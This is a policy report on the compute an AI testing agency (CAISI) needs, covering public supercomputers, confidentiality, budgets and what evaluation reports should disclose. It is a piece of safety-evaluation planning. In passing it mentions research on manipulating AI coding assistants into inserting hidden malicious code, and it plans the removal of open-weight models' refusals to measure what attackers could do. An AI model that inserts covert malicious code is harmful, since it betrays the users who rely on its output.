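The pilot was set to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent programme, Government Executive (2026) reported. In September, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single national portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply machines, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). By September, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators. The award pays for organisation and services, so it should make NAIRR easier to use without adding many chips.

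NSF has announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which may provide more compute. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) supports moving NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but would cut the agency's total AI funding to $655 million, from $965 million in fiscal 2025. In October 2026, NSF's *Super Intelligence* page still called NAIRR a pilot.

The hardware has improved since Summit closed. Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 H100 or similar chips at five federally supported sites. The largest groups are 608 on Vista in Texas and 456 on DeltaAI in Illinois. Sixteen chips could hold Mistral Large 4, so it would fit easily on either machine. But other researchers are also using these chips, and the list includes no H200s or B200s, the types on which CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

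Researchers already evaluate models on NAIRR machines, and the pilot's suggested uses include benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust". A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Cornell researchers used a start-up allocation to test how well models handle knots in a simulated rope.

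The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that uses DeltaAI, may be the most useful project for a government tester. It lets researchers run experiments on a large open-weight model on a shared server and get back the model's internal activations. This is close to the flexible remote interface that testers want from developers of closed models, so CAISI could learn from how it works.

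### Why NAIRR suits research better than confidential tests

CAISI may be eligible for NAIRR, but the award conditions are poorly suited to testing an unreleased model. Projects must make their research products openly available, and NAIRR publishes the lead researcher's name and details of the allocation on its website. An agency that has promised a developer confidentiality could hardly accept either condition.

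The application could also reveal a secret, because the committee that matches projects to machines includes a representative of every supplier. An applicant that wants only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the private partners. CAISSI would need to do that to avoid telling OpenAI about a test of Anthropic's next model.

Three months is too long to wait when a developer gives access for 30 days or less. CAISSI could apply ahead of time and keep a 12-month award ready, but NAIRR tells applicants to apply only when they can start using the machines immediately. Even with an award, CAISSI's jobs would queue with everyone else's.

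NAIRR offers a secure environment, but it is intended for statistical analysis of sensitive federal data. Testing a model on classified questions about weapons would require a cleared facility, and ordinary university machine rooms are not cleared.

NAIRR is much better suited to published research on testing methods. CAISSI could train graders, compare scaffolds or measure how much fine-tuning raises an open-weight model's scores, all without confidential material. A full assessment of a new DeepSeek model might not qualify, because NAIRR expects open results and CAISSI cannot currently publish its assessments.

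### The Energy Department's supercomputers

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have far more chips than the NAIRR sites. These four machines cover the main options:

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne | About 64,000 Intel Max | Scientists from many institutions |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | Classified nuclear weapons work |
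| Frontier | Oak Ridge | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | Scientists from many institutions |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Classified national security research |

One per cent of Frontier has about 48 terabytes of chip memory, almost three times the minimum for fully fine-tuning Mistral Large 4. CAISI would never need a large part of any of these machines.

In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced more AI systems with Nvidia and AMD, including one at Argonne with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a later one with 100,000. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the newsletter *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. Congress decides how much of that to provide. Some of the new machines depend on investment from companies that get a share of the computing time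 in return, so the laboratories may be less free to reserve them for government use.

The main difficulty is getting computing time when it is needed. Oak Ridge and Argonne award up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora through INCITE, an annual competition. Researchers apply by early summer for projects that start in January. CAISI would have had to apply about ten months earlier to test DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026. The laboratories' directors can also grant smaller amounts of time throughout the year, which would be more practical for tests.

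CAISI could instead pay to reserve part of a machine, since federal law lets one agency buy services from another. It would give up free computing time, but it could negotiate a guaranteed start date and its own confidentiality terms. This seems the best way to use a laboratory for tests that have to finish within weeks.

### Queues, chips and containers

Supercomputers run jobs in batches. A user asks for a number of nodes for a fixed period, waits for the scheduler to assign them, and loses them when the time is up. This works well for a training run but badly for an agentic test, which needs the model to stay available for many hours while tools run and attempts start and finish at different times.

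Oak Ridge limits ordinary jobs on fewer than 92 nodes of its Frontier supercomputer to two hours, according to its user guide, and has a separate queue for small jobs of up to 24 hours. A long hacking attempt by a model can take about 28 hours, which is longer than either limit. CAISI could save the record of the attempt and reload the model in the next job, but it would lose time on every reload, and it could not always pause a practice network cleanly mid-attack. Argonne avoids the problem for some users by keeping several open-weight models running as a service. A tester could ask for the same arrangement with its chosen model.

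Most AI software appears first for Nvidia's chips, so engineers may have to adapt or replace parts of it to run it on AMD's or Intel's. Frontier's and Aurora's chips cannot calculate directly in FP8, the one-byte format of Mistral Large 4's main version. If the software has to convert the weights to two bytes each, they take up 2.1 terabytes and need about 20 of Frontier's chips.

Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips handle FP8, but their processors use the Arm instruction set, and most practice networks contain software for Intel and AMD processors. So the model can run on the Grace Hopper machine while the network it attacks runs elsewhere.

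The practice machines that a model attacks during a test may have to run somewhere other than the supercomputer. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, normally runs them in Docker containers (isolated packages of software), but many supercomputing centres do not allow Docker because it can give users too much control over a shared machine. The centres' security staff would also have good reason to object to a model trying out attacks on their internal network. CAISI could keep the practice networks on its own isolated servers, as it can when a developer runs the model.

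Moving a test to such a machine could easily take an engineer several weeks. That is reasonable if CAISI then uses the machine all year, but a small team running a single test might do better to rent familiar Nvidia chips.

### Classified tests and the TRAINS Taskforce

National laboratories have an advantage in testing models on questions about nuclear weapons. Much of the information needed to write and mark a realistic test is secret by law, and only people with the right clearance can see it. The laboratories already have the experts, cleared rooms and computers.

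CAISI's formal link to government supercomputers is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024, chaired by CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Its first members included the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. Members agreed to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. The Commerce Department did not name the machines they would contribute or promise CAISI a fixed amount of time on them, so the taskforce is stronger evidence that CAISI can consult experts than that it can use the machines.

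The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, has tested closed models itself. In April 2024 it began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, with Anthropic's cooperation, to see whether the model could reveal dangerous nuclear information. A developer can therefore agree to a classified test without giving its weights to CAISI.

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The machine later moved to a classified network. This is the clearest US example of a closed model running on a government supercomputer. But OpenAI chose which model to supply, and installed it so that the laboratories could use it for research. To test models this way, CAISI would have to persuade each developer to install an unreleased model,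 in a version that does not refuse dangerous questions, perhaps several times a year.

### Research centres as assessors

Federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits run under long-term contracts with a federal sponsor, could also provide cleared facilities and staff. In an October 2026 Federation of American Scientists paper, Mingyan Liu proposed that the Defense Department designate some of them as independent assessors of frontier AI evaluation standards. The candidates include centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

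Under the proposal, the research centres would carry out the assessments, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors examine a service before an agency approves it. Unlike the research centres, FedRAMP's assessors usually get their fees from the companies they assess.

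Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Some also have suitable chips. MITRE built a cluster for federal AI work with 256 H100s and about 20 terabytes of chip memory, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's TX-GAIN has more than 600 Nvidia GPUs. Either could run the open-weight models in a normal CAISI test. These clusters may not be in the secure facilities, though, so CAISI would need to ask whether they could hold classified questions and how many chips were free.

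The proposal does more to make testing independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors most of the named centres, and the NSA, which sets the classified threshold, is part of the same department. A centre could catch technical mistakes but might hesitate to challenge its sponsor. Publishing the assessors' methods where possible would help outsiders judge whether a centre was deferring to its sponsor.

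CAISI could work with a centre without waiting for a new programme. NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity centre, run by MITRE. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for AI under the Commerce Department. A new centre would give the department more control over priorities but take longer to set up.

The centres are unlikely to solve their own compute shortages with NSF's supercomputers. ACCESS's *Allocations Policies*, which cover many of the same university machines as NAIRR, make a research centre's staff eligible only if their agency does not normally provide suitable resources.

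### The UK's AI Research Resource

When the British government set up what is now UK AISI in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for AI.

The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Grace Hopper chips. It cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The other original machine, Dawn at the University of Cambridge, has just over 1,000 Intel Max chips, the kind used in Aurora. Isambard-AI suits large open-weight models better because it has more total memory and runs Nvidia's software.

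UK AISI has said it has priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute. That figure included the country's planned exascale supercomputer, a much larger machine for general science. The government cancelled the project in August 2024 and revived it in a new form in 2025, so the institute could not use much of the compute counted in that figure. The number of chips the institute can reserve at short notice would be a more useful measure, but the promise of priority access did not specify that number.

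Even 5% of Isambard-AI, used all year, would give UK AISI about 270 chips. Renting that many at $6 per chip-hour would cost about $14 million, more than CAISI's entire reported budget.

The documented use is mostly research. Hackenburg and colleagues, a team that included UK AISI researchers, acknowledged Isambard-AI in a 2025 study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. This was a good use of a public machine because the team fine-tuned some open-weight models itself and published the results. The study does not show that UK AISI tests unreleased closed models on Isambard-AI.

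UK AISI has priority on Isambard-AI, but that did not help when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, because the institute did not have the weights. The United States could still give its own tester standing priority on public machines, as Britain does, to remove the long wait for time on them. An agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments could, for example, give CAISSI 64 chips all year and 256 within three days of a major release.

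### Matching the machine to the test

Public machines are a realistic choice for work on open-weight models, especially fine-tuning, and for classified work that needs the laboratories' experts. Most closed models still run only on their developers' servers. Developers sometimes agree to other arrangements, as with Venado, so CAISSI should ask for them when a test involves secrets that cannot leave a cleared building.

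| Machines | Confidentiality | Speed of access | Capacity | Software | Dependence on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Poor, since results must be open | Up to three months plus setup, or two weeks for a small start-up project | Enough for one large open-weight model at a time | Familiar on the Nvidia machines | Low on public machines, high for donated cloud time and models |
| Energy Department science machines | Negotiable under a paid agreement | Months through the annual competition, faster through a director's grant or reservation | Far more than CAISSI needs | AMD and Intel chips and batch queues require extra work | Low, but rising where companies help pay for new machines |
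| Energy Department classified machines | Strong | Depends on clearances and the laboratory's own work | Ample, if the laboratory can spare it | Needs approval before installation | Low for open-weight models, high for closed ones |
| Federally funded research centres | Strong where the cluster is in a cleared facility | Weeks to months to arrange, faster under a standing contract | Hundreds of chips at some centres | Mostly familiar Nvidia software | Low for open-weight models, high for closed ones |
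| UK AI Research Resource | Suitable for unclassified research | UK AISI has priority, but without a published waiting time | More than 5,000 chips, shared with researchers | Good on Isambard-AI, though its processors are Arm-based | Low for open-weight models, high for closed ones |

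## Writing the compute budget and checking that it was enough

Once an agency knows which machines its tests need, it has to set a budget, a schedule and a list of suppliers. It also needs a way to check afterwards whether the compute was enough, because a model that runs out of tokens gets the same low score as a model that lacks the ability.

### From a list of tests to a budget

The steps below are in order, since most of them need figures from the one before.

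1. List the tests, and next to each one write the decision that depends on it. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March sort CAISI's tests into four groups: general ability, national security (cyber, chemical and biological), quick evaluations of new Chinese models, and the resistance of AI agents to attack.
2. Write down the access each test needs and who holds the weights. If a developer has not agreed to that access, keep the test on a separate list and give it no money yet.
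3. Run a small pilot and estimate the tokens from it. Convert them into dollars for models on developers' servers and chip-hours for models the agency hosts, then add grading and practice networks.
4. Divide the work by the days available to get the tokens per second, the chips and the copies of each practice network that the agency needs at once.
5. Choose a supplier for each part of the work, and write down what the agency would do if that supplier withdrew.
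6. Set aside a reserve for surges and retests before committing the rest.

The fourth step can reveal shortages that don't show up in a yearly total. Suppose two developers each release a model in the same fortnight. The developers' rate limits are separate, so the agency can run both sets of tests at full speed. But each set needs about 50 copies of the practice network, so the agency needs about 100 copies at once, or 2,000 virtual machines if each network has 20. The machines are cheap, but a cloud company may not let a small customer start that many without notice.

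If the total is too high, the agency should go back to the first step and drop whole tests rather than halve the attempts on everything. Readers can see which question a dropped test leaves unanswered, but those who see only the scores would not notice that fewer attempts had made every result less certain. When a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95% interval for its success rate extends up to 28%. When it is given only five attempts and fails them all, the interval extends up to 43%.

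### What published budgets allow for compute

The most detailed public estimate of CAISI's needs, from IFP, is $84 million a year for a fully equipped centre. IFP budgets contracts and grants at 10% of the cost of staff and overheads, and compute at 8%. Staff and overheads therefore come to $84 million divided by 1.18, or about $71 million, and compute to about $5.7 million.

In the worked example, one pass through all the tests costs about $103,000 in tokens. Grading by a second model adds about $23,000 and the practice networks about $28,000, for a total of $154,000. The table applies IFP's share to five budgets that Congress, the administration or outside groups have proposed.

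| Annual budget | Compute at IFP's share | Passes it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026 appropriation) | $0.7 million | 4 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | $1.4 million | 9 |
| $28 million (fiscal 2027 request) | $1.9 million | 12 |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped centre) | $5.7 million | 37 |
| $100 million (Great American AI Act draft) | $6.8 million | 44 |

At $84 million, the share looks reasonable. Thirty-seven passes are almost enough to test 20 models in two configurations each, though paying for them would leave nothing for rented chips. At $28 million, the agency could not test all 20 models even once.

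The weakness is in tying compute to staff costs. Developers will release just as many models however few people the government's tester has, so a small centre needs to spend a larger share of its budget on compute than a big one. IFP also expects a finished test suite to last many years before it needs major updates, which seems optimistic for hacking tests because they will become too easy as models improve. If the long tasks needed 1 billion tokens per attempt instead of 100 million, $5.7 million would pay for about six passes, before the cost of grading.

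### The fiscal 2027 request and the stopgap

The president's request for fiscal 2027 would more than double CAISI's budget. IFP gives the figure as $27 million, while June slides from NIST (2026) show an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The money is for testing commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing Chinese models and assessing AI progress. The slide describing the increase has no separate figure for compute.

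The request would cut NIST's main research account from $1,249 million to $729 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The House bill would provide $725 million, excluding community projects, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. With an account that small, NIST's leaders would find it much harder to move flexible research money to CAISI, which is IFP's fallback.

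For now, the centre has neither the increase nor a full-year budget. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap law keeps most federal programmes at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December. On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that funds NIST. But by 24 November the Senate had passed none of the 12 regular spending bills and the House only three, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Senator Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate committee, wants another short stopgap until Democrats take control of Congress in January.

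The stopgap extends the modest funding terms of fiscal 2026. The explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, a minimum that some summaries describe as a ceiling. It allows "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could give it less. At $10 million a year, the centre would get about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, which has to cover salaries as well as compute. Stopgap laws also normally bar agencies from starting new projects, so the centre might have to wait for a full-year bill before signing its first long reservation of chips. It would be sensible to write two plans for 2027, one for $10 million and one for $28 million.

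### What the bills in Congress would provide

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June, would authorise much more for the centre, at $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The money would also have to cover other duties, such as licensing private auditors and reviewing developers' incident reports.

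Section 102, which would establish the centre in law, doesn't specify a sum for compute or mention a cluster. Its closest provision on testing infrastructure is a duty to coordinate with allies on building "testbeds and test environments". Title IV has separate sections on a programme for AI testbeds and on NAIRR, so some machines might come from outside the centre's budget.

Two financial terms in section 102 would help with compute planning. Appropriated money would stay available until spent, so the centre could carry a reserve from a quiet year into a busy one. The director could also charge fees, up to the centre's costs, to licensed auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and keep the proceeds without a further vote. This would remove one of the legal obstacles to funding tests through fees, as the FDA does for drug reviews. But section 102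 gives the centre no power to demand a model, and it would expire three years after enactment, leaving little time to operate a secure cluster whose construction starts after 12 to 18 months.

A narrower bill, H.R. 9363, has advanced further. The House science panel approved it unanimously in June with $20 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte, its sponsor, had proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls for a study to recommend funding amounts. If the Commerce Department carries out that study, a compute plan with token counts and chip-hours would give Congress a better basis for choosing a figure than it has had so far.

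### Three plans with numbers

The three plans below assume the agency wants to test 20 models a year, 14 closed and six open-weight. They use the worked case's tests and prices, and leave out salaries unless stated otherwise.

The plan with the smallest budget uses only developers' servers and covers only the 14 closed models. Each model gets one full pass with its safeguards off. Five come close to a dangerous threshold and get a second pass, after fine-tuning if the developer allows it. For those models, the agency also makes 42 attempts instead of 10 at each of the five most important long tasks.

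| Developer-server plan | Amount | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for full passes | 19 passes | $1.96 million |
| Extra attempts at the most important tasks | 800 long attempts | $0.14 million |
| Grading by a second model | 19 passes | $0.43 million |
| Practice networks | 19 passes | $0.53 million |
| Reserve for surges and retests | 25% | $0.77 million |
| Total | | $3.83 million |

The reserve would pay for about five more passes, for instance if a developer replaced a model halfway through a test. IFP identifies the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year, as another source of money for such surges. Another agency that asked for extra tests could also pay the centre for them.

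With this plan, the agency can estimate what each closed model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, and how the results change with more tokens. It can also check whether the safeguards hold, which takes only a few thousand short prompts to the released version. It cannot hide its questions from the developer, use classified questions, or confirm for itself which model it tested. If the developer does not offer fine-tuning, the agency has little chance of finding abilities that the model does not show in ordinary testing. The agency also learns nothing about what an attacker could do with an open-weight model.

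To fill that last gap, the agency could reserve 16 chips all year for routine tests and grading, and rent another 16 by the hour for each three-week test of an open-weight model. This would cost $1.61 million, slightly more than renting all 32 by the hour for the six tests, but the agency could also use the 16 reserved chips between tests.

| Added for open-weight models | Amount | Cost per year |
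|---|---|---|
| Reserved chips at $6 an hour | 16 chips all year | $0.84 million |
| Hourly chips at $16 an hour | 16 chips for 18 weeks | $0.77 million |
| Full fine-tuning at $16 an hour | 120 chips for six days | $0.28 million |
| Practice networks | 6 passes | $0.17 million |
| Reserve for surges and retests | 25% | $0.51 million |
| Total added | | $2.57 million |

The two parts together cost $6.4 million. The agency might save up to $0.4 million by grading the closed models' transcripts on its reserved chips, which would also keep the transcripts away from other developers.

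With the rented chips, the agency can compare Chinese and American models using private questions that it never sends to a Chinese company. It can remove an open-weight model's refusals, train it on good examples and measure what a capable attacker would get from it. It can also keep the weights and repeat a test years later. Its results for closed models still depend on the developers.

The third plan adds a secure cluster that could hold closed weights. The CAISI+ memo estimates $155 million to $275 million to set one up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run the whole centre, including staff. Spreading the setup cost over five years brings the total to between $98 million and $210 million a year. Even the low figure is more than IFP's budget for everything CAISI does.

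The cluster would not pay for itself in saved tokens, because the agency buys only about $2.1 million worth from developers in the first plan. The reason to have it is that the agency could test a closed model on classified material, fine-tune it without the developer watching, and know exactly which weights it was running. The agency still could not test a model whose developer kept the weights, examine how a company uses a model internally, or see how the product behaves behind its usual filters. It would also need the developers' servers until the cluster was ready.

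| Plan | Cost per year | Share of a $28 million budget | Main question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' servers | $3.8 million | 14% | What can attackers do with open-weight models? |
| Developers' servers and rented chips | $6.4 million | 23% | Would closed models do the same on secret tests the developer cannot see? |
| Secure cluster | $98 million to $210 million, with staff | More than three times the budget | What can models do if their developers won't share the weights? |

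Rented chips look like the best value of the additions, because $2.6 million lets the agency answer questions about six models that it otherwise could not test properly. The combined plan costs slightly more than IFP's estimate of $5.7 million, which suggests that the estimate is about right for a centre without a secure cluster. But a $28 million centre that followed IFP's 8% rule could pay for only half of even the developer-server plan.

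Testing the long tasks in stages, with most of them getting only three full-length attempts, would cut that plan's cost to about $1.8 million, which would just fit the budget. But three failed attempts at a task would be only weak evidence that a model can't do it.

### Signs that the compute was not enough

The clearest sign of too little compute is a success rate that is still rising at the token limit. An agency can check this from its logs, without further runs, by comparing the success rate at half the limit with the rate at the full limit. If the last doubling added several percentage points, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The agency can also check how the failed runs ended. If most of them stopped because they hit the limit, the score reflects the token budget as much as the model's ability.

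Running only a few attempts is a problem mainly when the model fails. One success in three attempts proves that the model can do the task, but three failures don't prove that it can't. Similarly, an agency needs to test further if a model without fine-tuning falls just short of a dangerous threshold, but not if it reaches the threshold. An agency with limited compute should therefore use its reserve on near misses.

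Tests that miss the deadline are likely to be the important ones. A long hacking attempt can take more than a day, so if the agency starts everything late, it will finish the short exam questions but not the attacks on corporate networks. The average score may then look complete even though it comes mostly from easy tasks. Starting the longest tasks first would avoid this.

Another tester's results can also show what the agency missed. Transformer notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about compute, because UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. But it is a reason to ask whether CAISI ran the same kinds of test and stopped sooner.

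Dependence on a supplier is easier to miss because it does not affect the scores until something goes wrong. The agency can ask how much of next year's work would stop if its largest supplier withdrew. Tests of a closed developer's models would always stop entirely if that developer withdrew, but relying on one cloud company to test open-weight models is a choice the agency should be able to justify. If donated credits paid for part of a test and the report omits them, readers cannot judge whether the donor had any influence.

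### Facts every evaluation report should state

A reader could check for all of these problems if each report stated the following:

- The model version, its settings and safeguards, and whether the agency held the weights.
- The token limit per attempt, with success rates at several points below it.
- The number of attempts and successes for each important task.
- The scaffolds the agency tried and any fine-tuning it did.
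- The days of access, and any tests it planned but did not finish.
- The total tokens or chip-hours, and their cost at list price.
- Who supplied the compute, who paid for it, and the value of any credits.
- What the developer could see during the test or remove from the report.

Most of this would fit on one page, and the agency should already have the figures in its logs and invoices. Few of the facts would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

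CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro does well on the first item because CAISI ran the weights itself and stated its settings. CAISI also gave its token limits, including 1 million weighted tokens for each hacking task, and acknowledged that it estimated the 32% success rate on hacking from part of the task set.

The report is weaker on resources. CAISI named the types of chip but not how many it used or what they cost, so another agency could not use the report to budget for a similar test. CAISI also measured the 32% score at only one, fairly small token budget. Success rates at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens would have shown whether V4 Pro was still improving when it reached the limit. Because CAISI tested the model mostly as released, readers learned little about what someone could achieve by fine-tuning it.

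The centre cannot currently publish such a page about a new model. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised this restriction with two White House officials. The draft Great American AI Act would not fully settle the matter, because the centre would need a company's consent to publish information that company had given it. That requirement should not cover the centre's own token limits, attempts and spending. Until it can publish the page, the centre could attach it to its confidential reports, so that the officials who use those reports know how much effort went into the tests.
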